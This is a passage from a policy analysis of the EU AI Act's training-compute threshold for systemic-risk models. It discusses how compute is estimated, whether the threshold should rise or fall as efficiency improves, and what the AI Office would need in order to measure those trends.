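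The compute used to generate text bought from a closed model of unknown size is harder to estimate, but the resulting error is often small. Suppose a developer buys 400 billion tokens from a model with 400 billion active parameters and misjudges the model's size by a factor of two. The developer's estimate of total compute will be off by at most 3.2×10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

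The objection is strongest for old datasets without records, and for an auditor who has only the finished dataset. This supports requiring developers to log the compute when they generate the data, rather than leaving it out of the total. For many models, including this compute would not change their legal status. A model like V3 would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens of its own training data, six times as much text as V3 trained on, before the extra compute took it over 10^25.

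### A threshold for the 10 to 20 most advanced models

The study by Erben and colleagues was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position. It covers how to measure compute as well as where to set the threshold. A provider would have to estimate its compute twice, once from its chips and once from the model's parameters and training tokens, and report the geometric mean. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives almost the same result.)

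The chip-based method counts all the computation that ran on the hardware, but it can't separate training techniques or estimate the compute of a closed model trained on someone else's chips. The parameter-based method can separate techniques, but it requires details that companies prefer to keep secret. The Commission lets providers choose either method. Since the two differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, a provider near the threshold might get 8×10^24 from one and 1.1×10^25 from the other, and report the lower figure. The geometric mean would be 9.4×10^24, within 18% of both.

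Erben and colleagues advise using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed capability. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold has to keep rising to serve this purpose. If reviews take place every six months, each new threshold should allow for a further doubling of training compute.

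The study considers three ways to update the threshold:

- An automatic rule could keep it a fixed distance below the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of it.
- Scheduled reviews could weigh the number of models caught, recent gains in capability and evidence on efficiency.
- A permanent expert body could assess the threshold continuously.

The executive summary recommends reviews twice a year, while the main text tends to favour continuous assessment. Each option has a drawback. An automatic rule gives leading companies a reason to adjust the timing or content of their disclosures to their advantage, scheduled reviews may lag behind the technology, and continuous assessment makes it harder for developers to plan.

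The case against tracking a fixed capability is partly practical, because experiments on efficiency at frontier scale are extremely expensive and a falling threshold would cover a growing number of old models. The study's projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 or earlier range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to plan for, but it shows why a regulator might worry about its workload. When a capability spreads to models that need less compute, Erben and colleagues would turn to other legal tools before lowering the threshold, which they would do only as a last resort.

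However, the models with the most compute are not always the most capable. Meta used more than eleven times V3's compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and the two performed similarly. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed both. So even a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models needs to know how fast followers catch up. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a developer that matches the leader within a year if the compute needed falls 10× a year, or within about two years if it falls 3× a year. Both figures assume that the leader used its compute efficiently.

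### Raising or lowering the number

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the rules for their own firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the existing threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to cross it within months.

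This is consistent with the evidence that the compute needed to reproduce a capability is falling. On the trend line from benchmark matching, a developer could match GPT-4's score in July 2025 with about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, 70 times less than the threshold. The governments are concerned with how many companies have to comply, while the trend line is relevant to how many capable models fall below the threshold. These two considerations lead to very different thresholds after only two years.

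| Aim | Yearly change | 10^25 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest training runs | Rises 4.5× | 2.0×10^26 |
| Follow a fixed capability, at the lower rate | Falls 3× | 1.1×10^24 |
| Follow a fixed capability, at Ho's best guess | Falls 10× | 10^23 |

Barnett argues that the threshold should follow capability, so governments must lower it if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and no state can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Governments therefore have to act before anyone trains one. But he acknowledges that full monitoring of training may not suit systems based on liability or company reporting, and the AI Act is much closer to those than to the ban he has in mind.

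Heim and Koessler's point, that efficiency gains only cap how fast a threshold may need to fall, helps to locate the disagreement. Let r be the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. Let a be the yearly growth in compute that, with methods held fixed, would produce the most capable model society can handle without extra oversight. Each year the threshold should then change by a factor of:

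a / r

If society does not adapt, a is 1 and the threshold falls at the full rate r. If a equals r, the threshold stays the same. For the threshold to rise 4.5× a year, a has to be 4.5 times r, which is about 14 at the lower rate in the table and 45 at the higher one. Raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs, purely because of risk, therefore assumes that society adapts as fast as the best models improve. That is hard to believe for dangerous knowledge of biology, but more plausible for software flaws that defenders can fix with the same models. The threshold would fall faster than r if a capability became more dangerous over time, for instance because companies connected models to more of their systems.

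Erben and colleagues rely on designation to cover dangerous models below the threshold. Designation is slower than the presumption because the Commission has to learn that the model exists and assess it, and the duties begin only when it informs the provider of its decision. The delay is a particular problem for models with downloadable parameters, since a provider can't recall every copy. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* notes that safety measures may be harder to apply once such a model is public.

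Raising the threshold fits the Act's wording and would let a small office concentrate on fewer models, but it would be safe only if designation worked quickly. The Commission's question-and-answer page also mentions adding further thresholds. A lower threshold for models with downloadable parameters would address the cases in which acting late does the most harm.

The Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states that September and preferred to handle the matter separately from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), in an internal list from February 2026 the Commission included a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk.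 In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

### What an office would need to measure the fall

The Commission now has much of the legal power it would need. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also demand information under Article 91. Providers of general-purpose models must document training compute, training time, design and energy use. The Commission's guidelines generally treat language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose.

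With these powers, an office could build a more accurate version of the public databases. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If OpenAI still offers GPT-4 in Europe then, the office could ask for its actual training compute. That would remove an uncertainty that alone makes the estimated yearly fall range from 5× to 14×.

The table lists what each method requires. The costs come from the estimates in earlier sections, and the last column shows how many authors a published example had, as a rough guide to staffing.

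| Method | Data needed | Computing cost | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction runs | Old and new training methods and text | About $45 million at 10^25 FLOP | 2 |
| Scaling-law fit | Size, training tokens, date and loss for 200 or more models | Running each model on the same text | 9 |
| Benchmark matching | Compute and test scores, especially for efficient small models | $53 for one model in a reported case | 1 |
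| Capability index | Scores on overlapping tests, and several sizes of model from each developer | Running any tests that are missing | 5 |
| Training with and without a teacher | Text from before strong chatbots, and a teacher's outputs | About $100,000 for the run without a teacher, at 1.4×10^23 FLOP | No published example at GPT-4's level |

For most of these methods, staffing would limit the office more than computing would. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A few of them could maintain a capability index and a set of benchmark matches, but every model above the threshold also needs attention. If 165 models pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as one projection estimates, a team of the same size would have between four and five models per person.

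Full-scale reproduction runs are probably too expensive, especially if the Commission is right that even one run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could instead fund targeted ablation studies, which remove one improvement at a time to measure its effect. A cheaper option is to request developers' own learning curves. Article 91 might allow this, but its purpose is to help the Commission enforce the Act, and a developer could argue that efficiency research goes beyond that.

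The records would also be missing for some of the models the office most needs them for. Providers of open-source models are exempt from documenting them for the authorities unless the models have systemic risk, and many of the most efficient models are open. By July 2025, the trend in the compute needed to match GPT-4's score had fallen almost to 10^23 FLOP, so the next models to match it with record-low compute may not count as general-purpose models under the Commission's usual test.

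The definition of compute also changes with the size of the model. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, while the cumulative figure also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Under the narrower definition, the compute recorded in the office's files for the distilled student in the earlier example would be about 18 times smaller. An analyst who compared large models under the broader definition with later, smaller models under the narrower one would see a drop in compute partly caused by the change in definition.

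To check the compute that providers report, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing it with energy use, cloud companies' records and benchmark scores. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so access to cloud records would depend on cooperation from other countries. Benchmark checks are easier, and Erben and colleagues would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The reported figure may be false, or the model may have set a new record for efficiency. An office that tracks the compute needed to reproduce a capability would want to examine the model in either case.
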